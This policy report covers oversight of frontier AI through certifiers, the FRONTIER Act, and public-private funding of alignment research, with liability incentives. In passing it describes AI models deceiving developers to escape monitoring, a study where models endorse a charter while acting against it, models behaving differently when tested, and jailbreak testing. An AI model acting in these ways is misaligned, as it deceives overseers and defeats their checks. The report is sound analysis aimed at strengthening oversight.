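| February 2020 | German Federal Court of Justice | In a health insurer's case, holds that a notified body can owe patients a duty after all |
| May 2021 | Appeal court, Paris | TÜV was negligent |

Patients therefore waited more than a decade for the Paris court to find TÜV negligent, and courts still had to settle individual damages. The EU directive could have prevented much of this by specifying whom a notified body must compensate and when.

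The European Court's rule also gives certifiers an incentive not to look for problems. A certifier must investigate once it has evidence of a problem, but it will seldom find any if it tests nothing and reads nothing. The French courts paid attention to PIP's purchasing records, which would have shown that the company bought far too little approved gel for the number of implants it sold. An AI auditor's check of computing records works in the same way.

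Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation of 2017, notified bodies must visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test products. That interval could still leave a dishonest company plenty of time to cheat between visits, and AI models change much faster than implants. But because inspectors could arrive at any time, manufacturers find it harder to prepare a factory for them.

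### The nuclear industry's peer reviews

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends a team to each nuclear plant to watch staff at work, report problems and rate the plant. Some of the team's members are engineers from other companies' plants, so they know the work well.

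An industry that inspects itself may go easy on its members, as the chemical industry did with Responsible Care. INPO did much better, and Joseph Rees explains why in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). Every nuclear company believed that another serious accident anywhere could close its own plants. INPO showed chief executives how their plants compared with others, which embarrassed those at the bottom. The industry's insurer also used INPO's ratings. INPO had a public agency behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could shut a plant down and had its own inspectors at each site.

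The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on the NRC, a public agency that could make failure expensive and impossible to ignore. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC shut the plant after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the plant's owner, calling the situation an embarrassment to the industry and the nation, and the company's president and chairman both soon left.

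American plants became much more reliable after INPO's creation. Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had financial reasons to keep their plants running.

INPO keeps its reports secret so that plant staff will speak frankly, so people living near Peach Bottom could not read the warnings that INPO had given the plant's owner. A campaign group tried to obtain INPO reports that the NRC held, but in 1992 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily. Outsiders therefore can't check whether INPO's ratings predict accidents, or how often plants ignore its advice.

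Secrecy is more tolerable when a competent public agency can see the reports, but that agency can fail too. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC had wanted an inspection by the end of 2001 but let the plant run until February. Its inspector general found that a wish to reduce the owner's financial losses had strongly influenced the decision.

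AI developers have proposed something partly like INPO. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, published in September 2026, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called on other leading developers to write shared standards for monitoring their models. Lehane wants these standards to complement compulsory federal rules, which fits the nuclear experience. But AI companies compete much more directly than electricity companies did in the 1980s, when most had local monopolies. A nuclear company lost little by showing its methods to an engineer from another state, whereas Anthropic is unlikely to want OpenAI's engineers reading its training records, so neutral specialists would have to replace the peer reviewers. Fear of a shared disaster may also be weaker in an industry where a rival's accident could bring a developer new customers.

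### Tools for supervising certifiers

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act contains some of the tools that these cases support. It is weakest on the tools that help employees and people who are harmed.

| Tool | Reason to want it | What the bill provides | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house experts | FAA relied on Boeing's knowledge | Expert panels to advise on licences | Dedicated money for testing staff |
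| Back-checks | PIP prepared for announced visits | Government can order a repeat assessment | A rule that a different certifier must do it |
| Power to revoke | INPO needed the NRC's power to shut plants | Compulsory revocation on certain findings | A public team to replace a lost certifier |
| Published findings | Peach Bottom's neighbours could not read INPO's warnings | Public summary and redacted report | A way for the public to challenge redactions |
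| Incident reporting | Ruptures gave warning of PIP's fraud | Report to government within 72 hours | A duty to review reports from the public |
| Whistleblower protection | Boeing's delegates felt pressure | Nothing specific | Protection for staff of developers and certifiers |
| Duty to people harmed | PIP's patients had to sue for years | Claims only for wilful misconduct | Liability for carelessness |

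In-house experts matter most because an agency needs them to use nearly all the other tools. They should regularly test models themselves, even those a certifier has already tested, or they will lose the skill. The bill would charge developers fees to cover the cost of registering them but has no similar fee for supervising certifiers. Congress could extend the fees to pay for a testing team.

Back-checks should be unannounced and done by someone other than the first certifier. The bill, however, would let the Under Secretary of Commerce ask the same certifier to repeat its assessment. A certifier that missed a danger the first time might well miss it again, and one that lied would have good reason to repeat the lie.

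Under the bill, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it has occurred. Such incidents include the theft of a model, loss of control over one, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Members of the public can also file confidential reports, but the Under Secretary is required to review only those from developers. That is a mistake, since outsiders may see the first signs of a problem, as surgeons did with PIP. The agency should also send incident reports to the certifier that approved the model and ask why it missed the fault.

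An engineer who knows a developer is hiding a dangerous model could report it through the same public channel, but the bill does not protect the engineer from being fired. Congress could copy the protection it gave aircraft workers in 2020 and extend it to certifiers' employees, who may be the first to learn that a manager has softened a report.

The bill also exempts certifiers' reports from freedom of information requests, so outsiders would see only redacted versions. Federal and state law officers can ask the Under Secretary to review a redaction they consider too broad, but journalists, researchers and customers can't. Some secrecy is necessary when a report describes how to defeat a model's safeguards. The government could still publish each certifier's record, including how many serious faults it found, how many it missed that a back-check caught, and how often developers carried out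 its recommendations. Publishing these figures wouldn't help an attacker, and outsiders could use them to see whether the agency tolerates a lenient certifier.

The bill departs most clearly from the lessons of PIP in how it treats people who are harmed. If an approved model contributed to a catastrophe, a victim could sue the certifier only for death or serious physical injury and would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. A certifier that followed the regulations would be immune no matter how poor its judgement was. The Paris court held TÜV liable for negligence, which would not be enough to establish liability under this bill.

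There is a good argument for giving AI certifiers some protection from liability. A catastrophe could cost billions of dollars, far more than any certifier could pay, and unlimited liability might keep every competent organization out of the work. Congress could still make certifiers liable for negligence up to a fixed amount, so that they have a reason to be careful but a single mistake wouldn't ruin them.

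### OpenAI and the FRONTIER Act

On 15 September 2026 OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act. It was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside assessment of AI developers, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. A company might support rules that would bind it because it hopes to control them, or because it is persuaded that they are good.

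The bill's text gives some support to the suspicious reading. In June OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had opposed making developers get government approval before releasing a model (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals*, 2026), and the bill doesn't require it. Developers would choose their own certifiers, and states could no longer impose new audit duties. Stan argues in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* (2026) that companies mainly want to influence which level of government makes the rules.

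A less noticed clause would make the bill's emergency orders the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the government tried another way, the developer could sue. This would protect developers from arbitrary orders, but it might slow the government's response to an emergency that the bill's drafters didn't foresee.

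Rozen (2026), in *OpenAI president urges AI safeguards as group he funds opposes regulation*, reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a group that opposes regulation and is spending millions on at least 48 congressional races. OpenAI replied that the donation was personal. Brockman had written in 2025 that being in favour of AI does not mean being against regulation.

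Stigler's theory applies less well to the bill in one respect. Rules that protect established companies usually burden newcomers, but under this bill a new company could grow very large before it had to hire a licensed certifier. Ball adds that big technology companies have often used existing regulation to their advantage rather than seeking new rules to keep rivals out.

There is also a serious case for the bill on its merits. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI, because it addresses them without writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom praises it for holding both developers and certifiers to a public standard, though Fathom has long campaigned for this kind of scheme. Lehane's explanation is that AI capabilities have recently jumped, which Lehane writes is also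 why OpenAI now supports some state bills it had previously declined to endorse.

OpenAI announced its support for California's SB 813, the law on designating certifiers, on 9 September, after the legislature had removed the bill's public safety standards and passed it. The Business Software Alliance, which includes OpenAI, had opposed the bill in August. OpenAI may have changed its mind as its models improved, or it may have waited until the bill was weak enough and likely to become law anyway.

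A company can support a good rule for selfish reasons, so its motives don't settle whether the rule is good. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, 2013) sets a stricter test. Anyone alleging capture should be able to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry intended and caused the change. OpenAI's endorsement alone does not meet that test. Congress could make the test easier to apply by publishing the amendments companies propose. For example, dropping the June draft's three-year limit on blocking state laws would be evidence of capture if a developer had asked for it, but not if legislators did it for their own reasons.

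OpenAI's reaction to amendments that would burden it would also be informative. Its June blueprint for federal law would build on recent state laws, including the one in Illinois (Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Legislators could ask whether it would still support the FRONTIER Act if a regulator chose its certifier, if employees gained whistleblower protection, or if states kept the right to require more. A company that simply wants effective inspection should accept most of these changes or explain why they would make inspection worse, while one that wants rules it can shape would probably resist letting a regulator choose its certifier and letting states require more.

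If the bill passes, the best evidence will come from the regulations. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write rules on certifiers' independence, what assessments must cover at a minimum, and the circumstances in which developers must fix problems. The public could comment on drafts, but companies have an advantage here. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on federal rules and found that agencies tended to change the rules to suit business commenters but not others. Researchers could compare OpenAI's comments with its public statements, and the draft rules with the final ones. If OpenAI argued for narrow access and optional fixes after campaigning for strong audits, the suspicious reading would look much more likely.

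## Paying for safety techniques with public and private money

A certifier can only check safeguards that somebody has already invented. Developers fund much of this work themselves, but not every technique worth having. A government can fund the rest, but it has to avoid paying for work that companies would have done anyway and avoid letting its private partners decide what researchers may study.

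### When a company will pay by itself

Suppose a company spent £10 million developing a reliable way to remove dangerous virology knowledge from a model while leaving the rest of its knowledge of biology intact. Once the method is published, every developer can use it without leaving less for the others, so economists would call it a public good. The company gets a safer product and perhaps a better reputation, but most of the benefit goes to people who might otherwise have died in an attack, and they pay the company nothing.

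A company will pay the full cost of a safety technique only when the technique's value to the company, allowing for the chance that the research fails, exceeds that cost. Otherwise a subsidy must cover at least the difference.

If c is £10 million and v is £3 million, the smallest subsidy that gets the work done is £7 million. The government should pay it only if the technique is worth at least that much to everybody else.

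Now suppose the company also expects the technique to win it contracts with hospitals, so that v is £12 million. It would do the work without help. If the government gives it £7 million anyway, the company spends £3 million of its own money instead of £10 million, and can spend the other £7 million on training a more powerful model. The public has paid £7 million for a technique it would have got anyway. The grant has no **additionality**, which is the extent to which public money produces work that private money would not have paid for.

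Officials usually can't tell how much a safety technique is worth to a company, and a company that wants a grant has an incentive to understate that value. Officials can ask several companies to compete by requesting the smallest subsidy, or check whether a company had already budgeted for the work, but neither method is fully reliable.

Companies could also share the cost. If four developers each value the technique at £3 million, they could pay £2.5 million each and all benefit. But if one drops out, hoping to use the result for free, the other three must pay £3.33 million each, which is more than the technique is worth to them, and the deal fails. A public contribution of slightly more than £1 million would make the deal worthwhile for the remaining three. A pooled fund can therefore need much less public money than a grant to a single company. Standards and insurers can also reduce the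 subsidy needed by making a safer model worth more to its developer.

### The Alignment Project

The largest experiment in pooling public and private money for safety techniques is the Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025 with £15 million. It funds alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend and stay under human control. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

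The public money comes from British, Canadian and Australian bodies. The private backers are OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, and also several philanthropies and investment funds. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The February announcements give no figure for any other backer, so outsiders can't work out how much taxpayers contributed or how much private money each public pound attracted.

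Support comes in three forms. Universities and non-profits can receive grants, typically of £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers can also get computing time, with up to £5 million in cloud credits available, according to Greenberg's *UK AI Security Institute Launches New £15M Project*. Companies may instead receive venture capital from investors in exchange for a share of the business.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that the grants cover all eligible costs. That is reasonable for a university mathematician, who will probably never earn anything from a theorem about AI oversight. But if a technique is worth £3 million to a company (v = £3 million), a full grant would give the company £3 million more than it needs, so it makes sense to send companies to investors instead. Investors need a product to sell, however, so venture capital suits monitoring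 software better than a theorem or another technique that every developer ought to use for free.

#### Who chose the projects

More than 800 applications arrived from 466 institutions in 42 countries. AISI's "research sponsors" judged them on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the strength of the team. They shortlisted 101 and spent a few weeks helping those applicants improve their plans. A separate panel then assessed the full proposals without the sponsors, who might have favoured projects they had helped to shape. A selection board made the final decisions, and 60 projects won funding.

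The published rules on conflicts of interest give little detail. They state that reviewers will take conflicts into account from the first stage, but not whether, for example, a reviewer who owns shares in an AI company must step aside. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* also allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. A company could choose criteria that direct its money towards topics convenient to it.

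OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* states that the company's grant does not influence the selection process. This is plausible for the first round, since OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, and its money allowed more of them to go ahead. Anthropic and AWS, however, had backed the fund from the start. AISI could settle the matter by publishing which funder paid for which project, and whether any funder declined a project that the panel had recommended.

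A similar question applies to the expert advisory board, whose members guide the fund's research focus, according to UK AISI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio is a member, and LawZero, a non-profit he founded, won one of the first grants. Another adviser, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* also lists a Google DeepMind scientist among the advisers.

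The published procedure doesn't give the advisers a vote on individual grants, and LawZero may well have deserved its funding. A fund that excluded everyone with a connection to a developer or an applicant would lose much of the field's expertise. But publishing a list of who withdrew from which discussion would take almost no effort.

#### An early result

One of the first results is a warning about alignment midtraining, a technique that AI companies already use. A developer takes a model that has learned from ordinary text and trains it on many documents about how an AI system should behave, before later stages of training teach it to act as an assistant. Developers hope the model will apply the principles in the documents to situations that its trainers never demonstrated.

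In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested this with an invented shipping business in which a model had to choose a ship for each trade route. They trained the model on documents totalling 190 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to teach it to follow a charter of fair rules rather than pick the cheapest option. They then trained it on 8,192 sample decisions in which the charter and the cheapest option led to the same choice. In later cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time.

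The researchers repeated the exercise after changing 164 of the samples, or 2 per cent, so that the right answer was the cheapest ship even though the charter called for a different one. The model then followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, but it still endorsed the charter's rules about as often as before when asked about them.

In another test, Baines and colleagues demonstrated five of the charter's seven rules in the later training, so the model had only the documents to learn the other two from. Midtraining raised compliance with those two rules from 19 to 53 per cent in the largest model and from 26 to 37 per cent in a smaller one. These gains help, but a developer could hardly rely on such compliance rates for a rule against assisting with weapons.

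The business was fictional, and AI companies may do their midtraining differently, as the paper acknowledges. Still, a company has little reason to pay for and publish work like this, since every rival learns from the failure. The paper is also mildly reassuring about donors' influence, because a grantee criticised the approach even though Anthropic, one of the fund's backers, had published favourable results on similar training. One paper can't show whether other applicants avoided awkward subjects.

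#### The second round that did not open

In February 2026 ministers promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* stated that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason. AISI still expected to run other academic grant schemes.

Meanwhile, some of the people who had run the fund left AISI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and members of its alignment team set up Resolution, a non-profit research organization originally named Sequent. The founders don't connect their departure with the missing funding round, and the two may be unrelated. But a public programme that depends on a few specialists is fragile when a private employer can offer them more money and freedom.

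Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports that Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, promised it $108 million outright and another $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant process took six weeks. The total is more than four times the £27 million the coalition had raised for 60 projects, which is about $36 million at the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant.

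In *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI*, Quinn called the £27 million a "rounding error" beside the sums going into AI development. The comparison is a fair measure of priorities, but it is a poor guide to what the grants can achieve. If the fund spends all its money on the 60 projects, they will get about £450,000 each on average. That can support a small team of theorists for a year or two, but it would pay for very little work on training large models.

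#### Did the grants make a difference?

AISI's smaller Challenge Fund offers up to £200,000 per project for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", according to UK AISI's *Grants*. The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this condition, though applicants must declare money from other sources.

Shared funding makes it hard to judge additionality, or whether a funder's money made a difference. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) acknowledges support from the German research ministry, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's research programme, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and others. Any one of them might have been essential, or the work might have gone ahead without several of them. If each funder claims the paper as its own achievement, the public will count the same success many times.

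AISI could test whether its grants made a difference by following the 41 shortlisted projects it did not fund and counting how many went ahead anyway. If 30 found other money and produced similar work, the grants probably changed little. If only five did, the case for another round would be much stronger. The funded proposals were presumably better on average, so the most useful comparison would be between those that narrowly won funding and those that narrowly missed it.

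### Other programmes that share the cost

| Programme | Money | Who runs it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project | £27 million, public and private | UK government institute | First round funded; second unlikely in 2026 |
| AI Safety Fund | More than $10 million from companies and philanthropies | Industry association | Two rounds finished; spending what remains |
| Safeguarded AI | £59 million, mainly public | UK research agency | Open to cybersecurity proposals in September 2026 |
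| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years, public | Federal government, with a research programme at CIFAR | Supporting research with private co-funders |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20 million, public and philanthropic | US National Science Foundation | Took applications in 2023 and early 2024 |

The AI Safety Fund, which began in October 2023, is the closest private equivalent to the Alignment Project. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid into it. The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, first administered the money. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the companies' own association, the Frontier Model Forum, has managed the fund since then, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*.

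The change weakened an important protection. While Meridian ran the fund, the AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP* stated that the fund was independent of its donors and that critical views of them would not disqualify a proposal. These assurances are harder to trust when the donors' association holds the money, even if it behaves impeccably. A government adding public money to such a fund should require a separate administrator and name a replacement in advance in case the first one closes.

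The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, which the non-profit SecureBio developed to help measure whether models could assist with dangerous virology. Certifiers need tests like this, but no single developer would gain much by paying for one that all its rivals could use. In December 2025 the fund gave more than $5 million to 11 further projects, chosen from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It had invited the proposals about a year earlier, which is a long time in this field.

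Safeguarded AI is a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research. Its researchers are trying to prove mathematically that an AI system will behave safely. They need a description of the world in which the system acts, a statement of what counts as safe, and a proof that the system meets that standard. A computer can check such a proof with little computation, so a certifier would not have to trust the developer's work. The weak point is the description of the world, since a proof about an aircraft controller is of little use if the description leaves out ice.

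ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that several of the early theory projects had closed by September 2026 while others continued. The programme now aims to have fleets of AI agents model and verify critical systems, such as those that control physical equipment. ARIA has funded independent researchers as well as large universities, which makes it less dependent on any one kind of recipient, but the state bears nearly all the risk.

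The Canadian and American schemes use public research bodies in a more conventional way. The US programme brought in the philanthropies Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and Good Ventures, while the National Science Foundation ran its usual academic review. This kept AI developers from helping to select projects, but the programme also went without their money and access to their models.

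### Who loses if the research fails?

Most of these programmes award grants, which pay for effort, so a team that finishes its work honestly keeps the money even if it finds that the method fails. The funder therefore carries most of the risk, which is appropriate for early research because even a negative result is useful.

Other instruments move some of that risk to the researchers. The table uses the earlier example of a technique that costs £10 million and is worth £3 million to the company. Its figures for prizes and purchase commitments are based on an even chance that the research succeeds.

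| Instrument | Who loses if the research fails | Support needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | Mostly the government | £7 million | May pay for work that would happen anyway |
| Matched funding | Government and company | £7 of public money for every £3 of private money | An ordinary one-for-one match is too small |
| Tax credit | Company and government | 70 per cent of spending | Rewards every company that qualifies |
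| Prize | Researchers | £14 million | Excludes teams without capital |
| Advance purchase commitment | Researchers | Payments worth £14 million | Needs a precise description of the product |

**Matched funding** gives the government some evidence that a company values the work, because the company must spend its own money. But if a technique costs £10 million and the match is one-for-one, each side pays £5 million. A company that values the technique at £3 million would refuse, and one that values it at £12 million would accept £5 million that it didn't need.

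Tax credits have the same fault on a larger scale. A credit of 20 per cent would return £2 million to each company, but the first would still be unwilling to invest. Officials don't choose between projects, which reduces favouritism, but they must still decide what counts as safety research. A developer could, perhaps correctly, describe almost any improvement in a model's reliability as safety work.

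Prizes cost the public nothing unless somebody succeeds. But a company has to risk its own money to compete, and if its chance of success is even, the prize has to be £14 million to be worth £7 million in advance. A university group with no savings can't take that risk, however good its idea is. A small grant to begin the work and a prize for finishing it would let more teams compete.

The Alignment Project normally pays its grants monthly in arrears, after progress reports, so a small non-profit has to find its first month's wages elsewhere. If a team can't finish, the funders may end the grant or ask for some of the money back. To manage risk, Coefficient Giving holds back about a third of its grant to Resolution until the organization has hired enough people and needs the computing power. For expensive research, holding back part of a grant is probably better than paying everything at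 the start or paying only for success.

### Buying a technique before it exists

In an advance purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that meets a stated specification, if anyone makes it. The best-known precedent was for a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies had little reason to build factories to supply children whose governments couldn't afford the vaccine.

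In 2009 Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to a fund. A manufacturer that joined had to supply poor countries for ten years at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, the fund paid it another $3.50 a dose until its share of the money ran out. Each company's share of the fund matched its share of the target of 200 million doses a year.

For example, GSK and Pfizer each initially promised 30 million doses a year, or 15 per cent of the target. Each could therefore earn $225 million, or 15 per cent of $1.5 billion. At $3.50 a dose, the bonus covered about 64 million doses, a little over two years' supply. The companies then had to keep selling at the lower price, so the donors had bought a long period of cheap vaccine as well as the first deliveries.

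A decade later, the economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reported that the programme had immunised about 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Nobody can be sure how many of those children would have been vaccinated anyway. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, objected that the programme paid large companies for a product they had already developed. An earlier pneumococcal vaccine had indeed been on sale since 2000, so the commitment is better evidence that such promises can expand supply than that they can prompt a new invention.

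#### What would count as a working technique?

The donors could write a usable specification because doctors already knew what the vaccine had to do. It had to protect against strains that caused at least 60 per cent of serious cases in the region, including three named strains. An independent committee judged whether a product qualified.

A government could fund a narrow AI safeguard in a similar way. British government testers already measure how long it takes to find a universal jailbreak, and recently needed seven to ten hours. A government could promise £20 million for a technique that raised this to 200 hours on models from three developers, while lowering the models' scores on legitimate biology questions by no more than 1 per cent. It might pay the inventor £4 million for each of the first five developers to deploy the technique.

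An inventor with an even chance of earning the full £20 million has an expected reward of £10 million, which is more than the £7 million gap in the earlier example. Payment should depend on adoption because a safety technique protects people only if developers use it. But this is riskier for the inventor than it was with vaccines, because there are only about a dozen frontier developers, compared with millions of children to vaccinate. If two developers refused to use a rival's invention, the inventor could lose a large part of its reward for reasons unrelated to quality. The government could reduce this risk by paying half the money when the technique passes the tests.

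Inventors might also tailor a technique to the attacks in the test. Unlike germs in a clinical trial, some models can detect that they are being tested and may behave differently as a result. The government would have to keep its attacks secret, change them often and retest the technique after models improve. Otherwise it could spend £20 million on a defence that works only against outdated attacks.

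Specifying alignment as a whole is much harder. In the shipping experiment, two versions of a model endorsed the same charter in conversation but made very different decisions. A buyer who had judged them by their answers would have paid for both. Until researchers can measure what a model will do in unfamiliar situations, grants are a better way to fund alignment work. Purchase commitments are more promising for jailbreak resistance and protection against model theft, because a buyer can at least hire a skilled attacker to test them.

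### Who sets the research agenda?

A donor can shape research by limiting what its money can buy, even if it never rejects a critical proposal. In August 2026, the AI company Thinking Machines offered safety researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). The credits are useful to anyone studying models whose weights are public, but they won't pay for a lawyer or a biologist's laboratory study.

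A more troubling restriction was that the AI Safety Fund would support only work on models already in service, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. The restriction was practical, since outside researchers can reach those models most easily. But some of the greatest dangers may come from models that developers use internally, as in the attack on Hugging Face, and a fund with this rule can't pay for research on them.

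Public leadership offers some protection against developers' priorities setting the research agenda. UK AISI wrote the Alignment Project's agenda and says it chose areas because it thought the field underrated them. It invited mathematicians, economists and cognitive scientists as well as AI specialists. One grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris and their colleagues, who are studying how rules and incentives might keep AI systems under control, a topic that a developer facing a release date would probably not have started with.

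A public agenda can reflect the tastes of a small group. Resolution plans to work on several of the subjects the Alignment Project supported, such as learning theory and game theory, and some of the same people will lead the work. If they are wrong about these subjects, much of the field's public and philanthropic money could go to the same unproductive research. Reserving perhaps a fifth of a fund for proposals that reviewers disagree about would be an inexpensive way to reduce that risk.

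Independence from AI companies has advantages. Resolution's founders chose not to join a developer partly because they might "need to yell" if they found that alignment was harder than companies hoped. They also think that safety research inside the companies has narrowed to too few approaches. Yet Resolution began with a single donor, and it expects more philanthropic money to come from the OpenAI Foundation and from people made rich by Anthropic's stock market flotation. Even if donors whose wealth depends on AI companies never interfere, a grantee may hesitate to criticise those companies.

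Experts who advise governments on spending can have a financial interest in the advice they give. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends public-private partnerships to invest in AI security. Three people named in its disclosure statement work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing, and according to the statement, the recommendations could expand Irregular's market. This disclosure is exemplary, but a government should still seek advice from people who won't bid for the contracts.

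#### Ownership of the results

Researchers keep the intellectual property they create with an Alignment Project grant, and in exchange they give the project a free, worldwide licence that it can pass on to others. In principle, AISI could give a successful safeguard to every developer at no charge, which the public-good argument supports. The guidance for applicants doesn't specify whether the corporate backers may use the licence on special terms. A simple rule would give no backer access before its competitors, except to fix an urgent fault.

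Limits on publication depend on the project and the source of its money. A short delay is reasonable if a paper describes how to defeat a safeguard that is still in use. For investor-backed projects, UK AISI warns of "additional considerations" about commercial information. These could turn a public technique into one company's secret. If public money pays for part of such a project, the contract should set a date for making the results public, even if the business fails.

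Some funders restrict who can lead the projects they pay for. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) allows companies to take part in projects but not to lead them. This keeps academic teams in control while letting them benefit from a company's engineers, although a company that supplies the only suitable model will have influence even if it does not lead the project.

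#### Safety work that also makes models stronger

Some safety techniques make AI systems more capable. Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. It became a leading alignment technique and also turned language models into products people wanted to use.

One of the Alignment Project's own grants also funds work that could improve both safety and performance. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford University are testing a way to make AI training more predictable, so that developers can steer it towards safer results. They will also examine whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. If it does, even developers with no interest in safety would have a reason to adopt it.

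Some safety techniques could also help attackers or speed up AI development, but refusing to fund any of them would exclude some of the best ideas. A funder can instead ask applicants to estimate how large these risks are and have reviewers from outside the field check the estimates. It can also fund the safety application first and decide whether to publish once the results are known. Resolution plans to publish openly by default, after checking each result for possible misuse.

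The subsidy condition also helps here. A method that makes models faster or more useful has a high v, so companies will probably pay for it themselves. Public money can do more for a method that makes a model slightly slower or less popular but much harder to misuse, because the company's v is low and the public's benefit is high.

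## Using liability, insurance and procurement to reward safer systems

Courts, insurers and government buyers can give developers a reason to use an existing safety technique, but only if they can tell which developers use it, for example through certification.

### When a safeguard pays for itself

A developer that cares only about money will adopt a technique when

D + P + S > C

D is the fall in the damages the company expects to pay from its own funds, P is the fall in its insurance premiums, S is the profit from extra sales, and C is the cost of the technique.

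Suppose a filter that blocks dangerous biology answers costs $8 million a year. Without it, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that the model contributes to an accident causing $1 billion of harm. The filter cuts that chance to 1 per cent, which prevents $10 million of expected harm a year, so it is worth its cost.

The developer gets less than the full benefit because victims have to prove in court that it was careless. Suppose they would succeed half the time and an insurer would pay the first $200 million of the award. The filter then reduces the developer's expected payments by $4 million a year and the insurer's by $1 million.

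If neither the insurer nor the customers can tell whether the filter works, the developer would spend $8 million to save $4 million, so it will not adopt the filter. If they trust a certificate showing that it works, the insurer can cut the premium by $1 million, and new contracts with hospitals might bring in $4 million of profit. The benefits would then total $9 million, so the developer adopts the filter, provided the certificate costs less than $1 million a year.

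Liability gives companies too little reason to prevent catastrophes whose damages they couldn't pay. Suppose a safety technique would let a start-up worth $20 billion halve the yearly chance of a $1 trillion disaster, from one in 1,000 to one in 2,000. The technique would be worth $500 million a year to the public. But the start-up can't lose more than the $20 billion it has, so even if victims were certain to win in court, its expected damages would fall by only $10 million a year. It would refuse to spend $50 million on the technique. Lawyers call such a company "judgment-proof" because it could never pay what a court ordered. LawAI cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and no developer could pay for a disaster of that size.

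### What a certificate is worth in court

Legislators can make a certificate more valuable by giving it a legal effect. California considered several while it was writing SB 813.

The March 2025 version gave almost full protection from liability, often called a safe harbour. Nobody could win damages for injury or property damage caused by an AI system that a private body had certified, except for intentional misconduct. California's Senate Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of them killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the software's developer liable.

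The author then agreed to replace this protection with a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes the developer took reasonable care until the claimant shows otherwise. According to the Senate Appropriations Committee's analysis of the May 2025 version, a claimant could overcome the presumption with any admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it. The presumption protected only developers, so a claimant could still have sued the car company in the example.

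The final law has neither. According to the text on GovBuddy, it treats the fact that an audit took place as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer can tell the jury about its audit, but the victim's lawyer can reply that the auditor never examined the version that caused the harm.

This probably adds little to what courts could already do. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not merely by what is common, so they may consider even voluntary standards such as NIST's AI framework. In opposing the original bill, the Consumer Attorneys of California argued that developers could already use compliance with a certifier's good standards as evidence of care, and that victims shouldn't lose their rights because of poor ones.

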